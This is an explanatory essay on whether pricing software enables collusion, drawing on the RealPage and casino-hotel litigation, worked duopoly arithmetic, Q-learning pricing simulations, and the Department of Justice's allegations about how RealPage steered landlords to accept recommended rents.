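# Pricing software and collusion: does it take computing power, or does the software cover for human decisions?

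## What pricing software does and when similar prices count as collusion

Pricing software recommends or sets prices. Online shops, landlords, hotels and filling stations use it, and in housing and hotels it is also called revenue management software. The European Commission reported in 2017 that a majority of online firms tracked their competitors' prices and that two thirds of those firms used pricing software (cited in Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026, *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*). Customers and governments have accused competitors that use such software of collusion, which means coordinating to keep prices above the competitive level instead of undercutting one another. In the American litigation over apartment rents, which involved software from the company RealPage, a federal court has approved a settlement of nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp,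 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The companies that settled deny any wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

People disagree about what makes this sort of collusion work, and each explanation calls for a different rule. If the danger comes from the computing, it would justify controls on the programs themselves. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews research on how to regulate them. If the danger comes from contracts, screens and excuses, the rules should cover how suppliers and their customers behave. According to the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, California recently took this approach when it amended its competition law to cover anyone who distributes a common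 pricing algorithm and coerces others into adopting the recommended price. If the danger comes from the data that competitors pool, the remedy is to cut off that data. In *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the Department of Justice proposed a judgment that would require Greystar, a large landlord, to stop using any revenue management software that relies on competitively sensitive data.

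Federal policy is unsettled too. The Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have asked the public what new guidance on collaborations among competitors should contain. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) replied that liability for algorithmic pricing should require evidence of coordination, and that parallel use of a software tool should not be enough.

### Three kinds of software

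The simplest pricing software is the repricer, a set of if-then rules that react to rivals' posted prices. Hillenbrand and colleagues built one for a market experiment, modelled on the dashboards that online sellers use. The seller picks a starting price, then one rule for when it holds the "Buy Box", the slot in which a platform shows only the cheapest offer, and another for when it has lost the slot. Each rule can keep the current price, jump to a fixed one, move the seller's own price up or down by a chosen amount, or match, undercut or exceed the rival's price. Two more settings determine what happens when a rule would push the price outside the permitted range. With whole-number prices from 2 to 10, these options yield 67,068 distinct strategies. A person chooses every rule and can tell from the screen in advance what the program will do. Hillenbrand and colleagues describe such tools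 as vastly more common in online retail than more complex ones.

Other pricing programs learn by trial. The seller sets a goal, usually profit, and the program tries out prices, records what each one earned and shifts towards those that earned more. Nobody writes a rule about rivals. Economists worry that several such programs, each learning on its own, could reach high prices and keep them there. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates this idea to around 2015.

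The remaining kind is a supplier's program that advises many competitors at once, typically after processing large outside datasets. RealPage sells landlords three such programs (YieldStar, its successor AI Revenue Management, and Lease Rent Options), which recommend rents for apartments. The Department of Justice alleges that the company controls at least 80 percent of its market by its own estimate, and that YieldStar and AI Revenue Management feed on unpublished lease data from competing landlords. Cendyn sells hotels and casinos a suite called Rainmaker, whose Guestrev product recommends rates by room category and market segment, according to Hospitality Net's listing *Cendyn Guestrev®*. Guests who are suing Atlantic City casino-hotels allege that the program continuously combines each hotel's unpublished prices and occupancy with those of its rivals and refreshes its rates several times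 a day, as the appeals court recounts in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*

Commercial products mix these types. A repricer may come with a chatbot that gives strategic advice, or with a ready-made strategy. The provider has an interest in promoting that strategy, since clients who avoid price wars earn more and keep their subscriptions.

### What collusion is, in numbers

Suppose that two sellers, A and B, offer similar products and have no costs. Each sells

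100 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price.

When A raises its price by 1, A therefore loses two sales and B picks up one of them. If A charges *a* and B charges *b*, A's profit is *a* × (100 − 2*a* + *b*). For any given *b*, that profit peaks where 100 − 4*a* + *b* = 0, so A's best price is (100 + *b*)/4. Likewise, B's best price is (100 + *a*)/4. Both conditions hold only when each seller charges 100/3, or 33.3. This is the competitive price, at which each seller maximises its own profit given what the others charge. Each sells 66.7 units and earns 2,222. The price is well above cost, which is zero here, because the products differ a little, so neither seller loses all its customers by charging slightly more.

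A single owner of both businesses would charge 50 for each product, which is the joint-profit price. When both products have the same price *p*, each sells 100 − *p* and earns *p* × (100 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 50. Each business then earns 2,500, while buyers pay 50% more per unit than before and buy 25% less.

So both sellers prefer 50 to 33.3. But if B charges 50, A's best price is (100 + 50)/4, or 37.5. At that price A sells 75 units and earns 2,812.5, while B, still at 50, sells only 37.5 units and earns 1,875.

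| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 37.5 | 50 | 2,812.5 | 1,875 |

A seller who undercuts a coordinated price to win customers is a defector. In a market that opens only once, defecting is always more profitable than charging the coordinated price, so two sellers cannot keep the price at 50, even if both intend to.

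Repetition changes this if B can see what A did and respond. Suppose both start at 50 and each returns to 33.3 permanently once the other defects. A defector then gains 312.5 once and loses about 278 in every later period. Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on δ, the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. Staying at 50 is worth 2,500/(1 − δ) in total, and defecting is worth 2,812.5 + 2,222 × δ/(1 − δ). Staying is worth at least as much as defecting when δ is at least 312.5/590.3, or about 0.53.

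Most businesses meet that condition easily, since a firm that reprices every day hardly discounts tomorrow's profit at all. Detecting a price cut quickly is harder. If B needs two periods to notice the cut, A gains from it twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.53, so δ has to reach 0.73. With a delay of ten periods, it has to reach 0.94. Such a delay can arise in apartment rentals, where a landlord can undercut the neighbours by offering a free month while leaving the advertised rent unchanged, so the discount doesn't appear in any listing.

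Punishment does not have to last forever. Suppose B always charges whatever A charged in the previous period. If A cuts its price to 37.5 for one period, it gains 312.5. When A returns to 50 in the next period, B charges 37.5, so A earns 1,875, which is 625 less than if it had never cut its price. The cut is not profitable for a seller that values profit in the next period at least half as much as profit now.

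Collusion is easiest between two sellers and gets harder as their number grows, because there are more possible defectors to watch. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on pricing by language models, notes that both the theory of collusion since the 1960s and laboratory experiments point to this pattern.

### Agreement and parallel pricing

A and B could agree by telephone to charge 50. They could also reach 50 without communicating, if each raises its price a little, sees the other follow, and learns that the other retaliates against price cuts. Buyers pay the same either way, but American law treats the two cases very differently.

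Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal cartel law of 1890, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, and courts read those words as requiring an agreement. FTC guidance describes price fixing as an agreement among competitors, whether written, verbal or inferred from conduct, to raise, lower, maintain or stabilise prices. Individuals can be imprisoned for up to ten years and companies can be fined $100 million or more, even if the price was reasonable. Similar prices alone are not an offence. Wheat farmers charge similar prices because their products are nearly identical, and filling stations that all raise their prices on the same morning may be passing on higher crude oil prices. A shop may lawfully match a competitor's discount if it decides to do so on its own.

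Silent coordination, which economists call tacit collusion, is also lawful. Sellers keep prices high by watching and reacting to one another, without any agreement. The US government explained the reasoning in a submission to the OECD, the FTC's *1999 mini roundtable on oligopoly*. In a market with few sellers, each one considers how the others will respond when it sets its price, and this can lift prices above the competitive level even when nobody has broken the law. Hovenkamp calls the agreement requirement a major obstacle to enforcement in such markets, and one that long predates artificial intelligence.

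These cases are hard to tell apart from outside. Conspirators seldom leave a written record, so courts accept circumstantial evidence, but they require more than parallel prices. The judges in *Cornish-Adebiyi* list the usual "plus factors": a motive to conspire, conduct against the seller's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. The second factor can mislead, as the worked example shows. A seller who holds 50 while its rival holds 50 passes up 312.5 in the current period, which looks like conduct against its own interest, but a patient seller would do this without any agreement.

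The line is harder to draw when competitors use software from the same supplier, because each has a contract with the supplier but may never have spoken to the others. Lawyers call this form of coordination a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. According to Hovenkamp, a supplier who collects figures from sellers and sends back a summary is running an information exchange, which is often lawful, but the arrangement becomes price fixing once each seller also commits to charging what the supplier recommends. Much of the dispute concerns sellers who may refuse a recommendation but mostly do not. Willkie's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) describes a possible conflict between appeals courts, which have reached opposite results on similar complaints about Rainmaker.

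### What "computing power" can mean

The claim that computers make collusion easier can refer to processing, experience or speed, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Processing means turning data into a price. In the example it takes a few lines of algebra. Real sellers don't know their demand formula, so they have to estimate how sales respond to price for many kinds of room or apartment, and a program helps with that. Hovenkamp thinks the calculation is trivial for current AI tools once they have the right information, and adds that a cartel can profit from a rough figure. In the example, if A and B settle on 40 instead of the ideal 50, each earns 2,400 and so gets almost two thirds of the possible gain over 2,222. The lower price is also easier to sustain, because the best undercut brings in only 2,450 and a δ of 0.22 is enough to deter it.

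Experience means the number of rounds a program needs in a real or simulated market before it prices well. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) let two learning programs compete in a simulated market where they could see only prices and their own profits. They could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of the simulations they had learned to punish price cuts enough to make a one-period cut unprofitable. In a real shop, 50,000 periods would take 137 years at one price change a day, or about five weeks at one a minute. A firm can train the program in a simulation beforehand, but then the result depends on how closely the simulation resembles the market.

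Reaction speed is a separate property, and even a very simple program can have it. A fast response shortens the time in which a defector profits, which is the detection delay in the worked example. Speed can also raise prices without any punishment. Suppose that A can change its price only once a week, while B's software responds within minutes with B's most profitable price. A knows that B will raise its price if A does, so A does best to charge 35.7, and B responds with 33.9. Both prices are above 33.3, and both sellers earn more than 2,222. *Who Leads and Who Collects* credits Brown and MacKay (2023) with the general result that when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology than others, prices rise for all of them.

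There are three competing explanations of how sellers collude through software. On the capability view, the machine's ability to learn, compute or react makes collusion possible. On the institutional view, collusion depends on monitoring, pressure to comply (for instance, through screens that make refusal tedious) and shifting responsibility onto the program, while the computing is incidental. On the shared-data view, collusion depends on a supplier combining competitors' unpublished data, such as rents, bookings or occupancy, and using it in pricing for all of them, however simple the program.

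## The case that capable machines make collusion possible

The law professors Ezrachi and Stucke brought the capability view into antitrust. In *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2017), they argued that programs that continually monitor one another's prices and adjust their own were replacing executives who fix prices in hotel rooms. Competition law targets agreements between people, so it was poorly suited to such programs. Economists then asked whether software might be better at collusion than managers are. Denicolò, Calzolari and colleagues (2019) surveyed this concern in *Algorithmic Pricing*, and the same four economists soon tested it in a simulated market.

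### Four ways to collude through software

Ezrachi and Stucke sort the possibilities into four types. In the Messenger type, people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015, for example, the Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, with agreeing on prices with other sellers and adopting algorithms to coordinate price changes. The Hub and Spoke type is the arrangement introduced earlier, with the supplier of a shared algorithm as the hub. In the Predictable Agent type, firms make no agreement, but each designs its own program to react to the market in a predictable way, aware that its rivals are probably doing the same. In the Digital Eye type, a self-learning program learns by experiment that high prices are profitable, possibly without the firm ever knowing.

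| Type | Evidence of agreement | Role of intent | Liability, according to Ezrachi and Stucke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Strong | Limited | Illegal in itself |
| Hub and Spoke | Mixed | Helps to establish the purpose and likely effect | Illegal in itself, or only after a court weighs the effects |
| Predictable Agent | None | May show that firms knew they were making tacit collusion easier | Possible under the FTC Act or the EU's rules on dominant firms |
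| Digital Eye | None | None | Unclear |

Ezrachi and Stucke (2024) later added a variant in which competing sellers use different software suppliers. They argue that competition among the suppliers need not restore competition among the sellers.

The Messenger scenario depends on people who agree to collude, and Hub and Spoke depends on a common supplier. Very simple software would be enough for either. The case that capable machines make collusion possible therefore depends on the Predictable Agent scenario, where machines react quickly, and the Digital Eye scenario, where they learn.

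### How a program learns a price by trial

Most experiments on self-learning programs use Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The method consists of a table and one line of arithmetic.

The table has a row for every situation, or state, the program can face and a column for every price it can charge. In pricing experiments, the state is usually the prices that the sellers charged in the previous period. Each cell holds a number, Q(*s*, *a*), which estimates the present and future profit from charging price *a* in state *s* and choosing the best available price from then on. The estimate discounts future profit by δ, as before. The numbers can start as rough guesses.

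In every period the program charges a price, records its profit, notes the new state and revises the one cell that it has just used:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here π is the profit from this period and *s′* is the state that followed. Max Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the largest number in the row for *s′*, which is the estimated value of the best action in that state. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far one new experience moves the estimate. At 0 the program learns nothing, and at 1 each new experience completely replaces the cell's previous value.

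Take sellers A and B from the earlier example, but let them charge only 40 or 50. If both charge 50, each earns 2,500. If both charge 40, each earns 2,400. If A alone cuts to 40, A earns 2,800 and B earns 2,000. Suppose that after some time A's table looks like this:

| Last prices (A, B) | Value of charging 40 | Value of charging 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 49,400 | 49,200 |
| 40, 50 | 48,000 | 47,700 |
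| 50, 40 | 48,100 | 47,900 |
| 40, 40 | 48,000 | 47,800 |

Both sellers charged 50 last time, so A's program reads the top row, finds that 49,400 is the larger number and charges 40. B stays at 50. A earns 2,800, and the new state is (40, 50), where the best entry is 48,000. That is the value of earning 2,400 in every period for ever when δ is 0.95, so it reflects earlier rounds in which B answered a cut by dropping to 40 and staying there. With α at 0.15, the revised entry for cutting is

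0.85 × 49,400 + 0.15 × (2,800 + 0.95 × 48,000) = 41,990 + 7,260 = 49,250.

The cut earned 300 more than holding the price would have, but the entry for cutting still fell by 150 because the cut led to a worse state. If the two sellers get back to 50 and A cuts again with the same result, the entry falls to about 49,120, below the 49,200 for holding, so A's program will then charge 50. Nobody wrote a rule about retaliation into the program. It accounts for the cost of B's reaction through the value of the next state. With δ at 0, the brackets would contain only the 2,800, and the program would keep cutting.

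A program that always chose the highest entry would never discover that it had undervalued some other price, so it has to experiment. It usually does this by picking a price at random with probability ε and the highest entry otherwise. Experiments lose money, since most random prices are bad. They also disturb the rival's learning, because the program's behaviour keeps changing. Researchers therefore tend to start with ε at 1 and let it shrink. In the main experiment below, ε after *t* periods is e^(−0.000004*t*), so the program still picks at random about 14% of the time after 500,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

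Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best policy under mild conditions when a single program learns in a stable environment. The proof does not carry over to two programs that learn at once, because each changes the other's environment as it learns. Economists therefore have to run the programs to see what happens.

### The founding experiment

In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak found that competing Q-learning programs restrict output and so raise prices. But the effect was even larger for programs without memory, which cannot punish a rival for what it did last time. The high prices might therefore only reflect poor learning, and a firm would soon replace a program that missed easy profits.

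Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set out to separate bad learning from collusion. They put two Q-learning programs into a simulated market in which each customer buys from seller 1, from seller 2 or from neither. Seller 1's share of the customers is

*q*₁ = e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

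and seller 2's share has the same form. The 2 stands for the quality of the products and the 0.25 for how much they differ in customers' eyes. Each unit costs 1 to supply. Economists call this logit demand and often fit it to real industries. Here the competitive price is about 1.47, at which 94% of customers buy and each seller earns about 0.22 per potential customer. The joint-profit price is about 1.93. At that price only 73% buy, but each seller earns about 0.34.

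The programs could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, and remembered both sellers' prices from one period back. Each program's table therefore covered 15 × 15 = 225 states and had 3,375 cells, one for each possible price in each state. The programs had no information about demand, costs or each other. Each session ran until neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

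Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-profit maximum − competitive profit)

The profit gain, Δ, is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions each, and the average gain was between 0.7 and 0.9 for every combination. It was 0.85 for the combination they studied most closely, which corresponds to both sellers charging about 1.77. The programs settled on the same constant price in just over a quarter of the sessions, and ended with unequal prices, cycles, or both in the rest.

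Several checks suggest that this was not bad learning. In about half of the sessions, neither program could have earned more given what the other had learned, and on average the profit they passed up was 0.2%. Without memory, the programs priced almost competitively. The gain also shrank when Calvano and colleagues made the programs short-sighted by lowering δ. With δ at 0.35 it was 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for 12%. At still lower values of δ it rose slightly, which theory does not predict. On the whole, the programs colluded when it was rational to do so and competed otherwise.

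In the most telling test, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, forced one to undercut the other for a single period, and then let it return to its learned strategy. Suppose both were charging 1.78, the most common outcome among sessions that ended on one shared price. Cutting to 1.62 raises the defector's profit for that period from about 0.32 to 0.36. In the next period, the other program lowered its own price by about 13%, whatever the size of the first cut. In this example, that takes its price to roughly 1.54, and if both programs charge that, each earns only 0.25. The two programs then raised their prices again, and in most cases they were back at the old level after five to seven periods. The cut reduced the defector's discounted profit by 3% to 4% and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

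After a small price cut, both programs cut further in the next period before raising their prices again. This makes sense as punishment, since programs that were just drifting back to their usual prices would not cut further. Punishment was also harsher in the settings where profits were higher, with a correlation of 0.76. The programs never adopted the permanent retaliation of textbook theory, probably because a random experiment would eventually have triggered it and trapped them both at low prices.

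All of this happened in a simulation. According to *Artificial Collusion*, a paper in *Management Science*, Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* that very high prices arise only if the programs' designers choose their settings jointly.

### Sellers who take turns

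Real sellers seldom change their prices at the same time. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2021), Klein had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, so each price lasts two periods. The products are identical, so the cheaper seller takes the whole market, or the two split it if their prices are equal. Total demand is 1 minus the price and there are no costs, so joint profit is highest at a price of 0.5, where each seller earns 0.125. The programs choose among seven prices from 0 to 1.

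Each program sees only the price that its rival is charging now, so the table has just 49 cells. Because a price lasts for two periods, the bracket in the update formula becomes

π now + δ × π in the next period + δ² × max Q(*s′*, *a′*).

Klein ran the market 1,000 times, for 500,000 periods each. In 667 runs the programs ended in a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither program could gain by changing its strategy alone. In 241 of those runs they reached the price that maximizes joint profit. When Klein forced a price cut in these 241 runs, the two programs undercut each other for a few periods until one raised its price back to 0.5. The defector lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut.

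So collusion does not depend on simultaneous moves, and the programs don't need to remember their own last price. The result does depend on how many prices the programs can choose from. When Klein gave them 25 prices instead of seven, hardly any run reached an equilibrium. Prices fell in small steps and then jumped back up, and the same program always made the costly jump while the other profited from it. Steady collusive prices became rare, but average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark.

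Klein also compares the programs with people. In a laboratory version of this two-seller game, which Leufkens and Peeters ran in 2011, human players did at least as well as the programs. If machines have an advantage, it must be in settings where people do badly.

### More sellers than people can manage

People struggle to collude in larger groups. Huck, Normann and Oechssler called their 2004 paper on laboratory markets *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*. Potters and Suetens, who surveyed such experiments in 2013, concluded that tacit collusion is frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. Ezrachi and Stucke, in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (2020), cite Huck and colleagues for the usual limit on the number of sellers and expect programs to exceed it.

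People fail to collude partly because cheating is tempting. In the logit market with two sellers at the joint-profit price, the best undercut raises the defector's profit by about 22% for one period, from 0.34 to 0.41. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the joint-profit price is 2.05, and an undercut to 1.50 raises profit by about 70%, from 0.20 to 0.34, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects*. But sellers need only moderate patience to resist even the larger gain. If a defector faces the competitive price forever afterwards, two sellers need a discount factor (δ) of about 0.40 and four need about 0.56.

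The rest of the difficulty must come from coordination. Four sellers who cannot talk have to find the same high price, recognise when a rival is undercutting them, and resume cooperation after a price war. A single erratic seller can make this fail for all of them. Ezrachi and Stucke think programs are better suited to this because they don't fear prison or lash out in anger, and they stick to their pricing policy.

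Calvano and colleagues also tested larger markets. The profit gain fell from 85% with two programs to 64% with three and 56% with four. When they let three programs explore for longer, to make up for the bigger table, the gain rose to nearly 75%. The programs still punished price cuts, generally for longer and more harshly than when there were two.

The best single piece of evidence for the capability view is that four programs capture more than half of the possible gain, while groups of four people almost never collude. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison is between separate experiments with different markets, and the programs get hundreds of thousands of practice rounds, which no laboratory subject does. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that in some newer experiments three or four people coordinated about as well as the programs did, and that they have no direct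 comparison of their own.

### Faster than customers can move

Software can nearly eliminate the detection delay in the earlier example, where A gained 312.5 by undercutting B for one period. If that period lasts a day and B's program matches the cut within 15 minutes, A has the lower price for about one hundredth of the day and gains about 3. If B responds before any customer has compared the two prices, A gains nothing.

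Ezrachi and Stucke consider this speed particular to markets with pricing software, where programs can also calculate the consequences of many possible responses before retaliating. Software companies have used the point in their marketing. Boomerang, which sells pricing software to retailers, promised that its product would "put an end to price wars before they even begin". The secretariat of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, took the argument furthest. It warned in a 2017 paper that sufficiently transparent prices and fast reactions could make collusion stable in almost any market structure.

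A rule that matches the lowest rival price every few minutes would be enough for Ezrachi and Stucke's Predictable Agent scenario, so their argument supports the view that computers matter to collusion but doesn't show that machine learning does.

To collude, fast software also needs an up-to-date view of the rival's price. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) simulates two Q-learning programs that reprice at random moments, and varies how often they do so simultaneously. Programs that could see the rival's current price colluded even when their timing was completely independent. Programs that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update needed nearly simultaneous updates to collude. Current prices are public in online retail, so the condition holds there, but it holds less well where the real price includes a private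 discount.

A program must also work out why a rival has cut its price. The rival may be trying to steal customers, or its costs may have fallen, in which case a price war would be a waste. The OECD's secretariat expected programs with a lot of data to tell the two apart better than people can. The founding experiment, by Calvano and colleagues, did not test this because no seller in it had lasting cost or demand changes of its own. The researchers list this among the open problems.

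### Collusion without a paper trail

Members of human cartels talk to each other, and investigators look for the calls, emails and meetings. The programs in these simulations never communicated, and nobody had designed or instructed them to collude. Calvano and colleagues write that the programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action". *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) defines algorithmic collusion as a case in which programs learn collusive pricing rules without human intervention, oversight or even knowledge. Such programs might raise prices as much as an illegal cartel would without breaking any law.

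Some economists doubt that pricing algorithms could ever collude on their own. Kühn and Tadelis, and separately Schwalbe, argue that competitors who want high prices still have to settle on one price and one way of defending it, and that laboratory evidence shows this is hard without communicating. Klein concedes that every known case of collusion with algorithms has involved illegal conduct by people.

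Ezrachi and Stucke reply that courts have long dealt with industries in which prices rose together although nobody could prove the sellers had been in contact, and that this is why courts insist on proof of an agreement. The reply is not decisive, because sellers may have talked without leaving proof. The simulations are more direct evidence against the doubters, because in them programs settled on a high price and a way of defending it using only information about prices and profits.

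At first, the programs earned high profits only with the partner they had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A firm that trains its program against a copy of itself before using it in the market should therefore expect to start near competitive prices when it meets real rivals, and to need some time before prices rise.

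Pricing software can collude without leaving a paper trail, but an agency can examine its strategy directly. The agency can obtain the program, run it in a simulation of the industry, force a price cut and see whether retaliation follows. Calvano and colleagues and Klein both recommend this kind of test, which would have been impossible with human managers, whose pricing strategies exist only in their heads.

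### What the capability view predicts

If the software's ability makes collusion possible, better software should lead to higher prices. A seller that replaces an if-then repricer with a learning program, or a slow learner with a fast one, should end up closer to the joint-profit price if its rivals also have capable programs. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning because it is simple, and they expected methods that update many table entries at once to learn faster.

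Collusion should also appear where people had failed at it, especially in markets with three or more sellers or with sellers that differ. Economists usually regard unequal costs as an obstacle to collusion, because the sellers must agree on how to share the gains as well as on a price. In the simulations, cutting one seller's unit cost to a quarter of the other's reduced the profit gain only from 85% to 71%. Random swings in demand reduced it to 70–80%, depending on their size. The gain fell furthest when a competitor kept entering and leaving the market, but it was still just under 60%, even though many price cuts became profitable.

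Ezrachi and Stucke limit this prediction to concentrated markets with similar products, where programs can monitor prices and punish cuts, newcomers find it hard to enter, and no buyer is large enough to tempt a seller into a private deal. If they are right, independent sellers in those markets should be able to collude using only public prices, even if their programs come from different suppliers, without pooling private data or pressing staff to accept recommendations. Evidence that simple programs do as well as sophisticated ones, or that high prices disappear once users may freely override the software, would count against the view.

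## The case that the software organises and excuses human decisions

Price cuts usually start with a person. A leasing agent with an empty apartment and a hesitant applicant can get a lease signed most quickly by lowering the rent. On the institutional view, pricing software keeps rents up by making such cuts harder. It gives staff a price, records who departs from it, makes departing from it tedious and supplies an answer when a tenant complains. The price could come from a sophisticated model or from a clerk with a calculator.

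Most of the evidence concerns RealPage. In January 2025 the Department of Justice and ten states filed an amended complaint that uses RealPage's training material, emails and meeting chats to describe how the company gets landlords to follow its recommendations. The government's lawyers chose the quotations, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage settled with the federal government without a trial and without admitting anything. The company's side complained at the time of "misinformation" about the software, according to NMP's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states is still pressing its own claims.

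### From recommendation to rent

By 9:30 each morning, a building's property manager is supposed to review the recommended rent for every floor plan, or group of similar apartments. The manager can accept the recommendation, keep yesterday's rent or enter another figure. The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage made accepting much faster than the alternatives. A manager can accept all the recommendations at once but has to refuse them one by one, even to keep yesterday's rent. Each refusal needs a written reason based on something the model cannot take into account, such as nearby construction. Preferring another price is not enough. One client complained that the company seemed to have made it hard to do anything but accept.

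When a property manager rejects a recommended rent, the refusal and the reason go to a pricing adviser, who usually works for RealPage. If the adviser is not persuaded, the dispute moves up to the landlord's regional manager, who is typically the property manager's boss. The adviser also calls in the regional manager when a property manager wants to lower a rent that the software has recommended raising. The Department also alleges that in at least 683 ZIP codes a single RealPage adviser handles buildings run by different landlords, and that the company does nothing to prevent this even where the buildings compete. If that is true, a person sometimes acts as the go-between for competing landlords.

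Auto-accept makes the morning decision unnecessary. By default it adopts any recommended change of up to 3% in a day and 8% in a week. Landlords can change these limits, switch the feature off, or choose a partial setting that takes an oversized change as far as the limit allows. With a daily limit of 4%, for example, a recommended rise of 5% becomes 4%. The default limits are loose enough that a rent of $2,000 could reach about $2,720 after four weeks, if it rose 8% a week, without the landlord approving any of the increases.

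RealPage's guidance allegedly told staff to confirm that auto-accept was on when a new client joined. If the client did not want it, advisers learned to suggest switching it on with limits of 0%, at which it adopts no price changes. This setting doesn't benefit the client, but it makes the adviser's next request easier, because the adviser only has to ask the client to widen a limit. RealPage also trained its advisers to hold an "accountability conversation" with clients who were slow to widen their limits.

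RealPage's requirements also cover staff training and pay. Landlords who want to use their own revenue managers in place of RealPage's advisers must first send them on a course of several days, with supervised pricing calls and a written exam. Landlords who use the advisory service agree to quote applicants only the software's prices, to change leasing agents' commissions to encourage revenue growth, and to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy. RealPage also tells clients to stop haggling and to end concessions such as a free month, which rivals find hard to see. A company presentation from 2023 showed concessions falling from roughly 30% of units in 2013 to under 15%. A stronger rental market would also have reduced concessions, so not all of the decline can be attributed to RealPage's advice.

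Paying staff for revenue, as the new commissions do, makes them serve their employer better but does not stop the employer from competing. In the earlier example of sellers A and B, suppose that B charges 50 and A lets its sales agent set the price. An agent who earns a fee per sale wants the lowest price A will allow. An agent who earns a share of revenue picks 37.5, A's most profitable undercut. A landlord with no wish to collude might also want written reasons and an appeal to the boss, so that staff serve it better. The institutional view can explain collusion only if something holds the landlords themselves to prices that each of them could profitably undercut.

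### Rules that work in one direction

RealPage's "guardrails" come closest to organising and excusing human decisions. They are rules that people at the company wrote to adjust a calculated price before the landlord sees it. The Department of Justice describes four, all of which use competing buildings' rents or other private data.

| Guardrail | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | The calculated rent is below the bottom of the range that comparable buildings charge | Keeps the recommendation from going below that level |
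| Governor | Today's best price promises less revenue than yesterday's | Substitutes the recent average price |
| Revenue protection | Demand looks too weak to fill the target number of apartments | Lowers the target, then finds the best price for the smaller number |
| Sold-out mode | A floor plan reaches its target occupancy, even if some units are empty | Recommends the highest rent among comparable buildings |

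The software can recommend rents above the top of the range, and the governor accepts today's best price when it is expected to bring in more revenue than yesterday's. Until 2022, sold-out mode aimed for 95% of the highest rent that the same apartments had recently earned. RealPage then changed the target to 100% of the competitors' top rent.

These rules weaken the capability view, because if the calculation alone produced high rents, RealPage would not have needed rules to stop it from recommending lower ones. According to the complaint, a RealPage data scientist said that in one case the model calculated a lower rent and revenue protection blocked it.

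RealPage gave a different explanation to a landlord who complained in June 2023 that something in the model was "broken", because rents were barely falling although many apartments stood empty in a busy season. It said the landlord would earn more by leasing fewer units at higher rents. That can be true for a landlord acting alone. Nine apartments at $2,000 bring in $18,000, while ten at $1,750 bring in $17,500. If this is all the rule does, it has nothing to do with collusion. But if the data scientist was right, the rule holds rents above the level the software had found best for that landlord. Distrust of a noisy estimate could justify limiting sudden changes, but it would justify limiting increases as well as decreases.

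The guardrails would also make a cartel harder to sustain. Software that holds rents up while a neighbour discounts weakens the retaliation that deters undercutting. A landlord who refuses the recommendations, or never buys the software, therefore has more to gain from undercutting. Collusion of this kind would need many landlords to adopt the software and few to depart from its recommendations. That would explain why RealPage worked so hard to get landlords to accept them, although any supplier wants its customers to use its product.

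### Whether a business can fall for a dark pattern

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for an interface that steers users against their own preference. A typical example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. By the government's account, RealPage's screen also makes one choice easier than the other. In a business, however, it is less clear whose preference counts, because the property manager uses the screen, the management company holds the licence, and someone else may own the building.

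The term does not fit the property manager well. The screen works against what the manager would choose, but the employer may have bought it for that reason. One client told RealPage that the advisers' checks were useful because they stopped property managers from acting on their emotions. A company that makes its staff justify discounts in writing is supervising them, much as it does when it asks for receipts.

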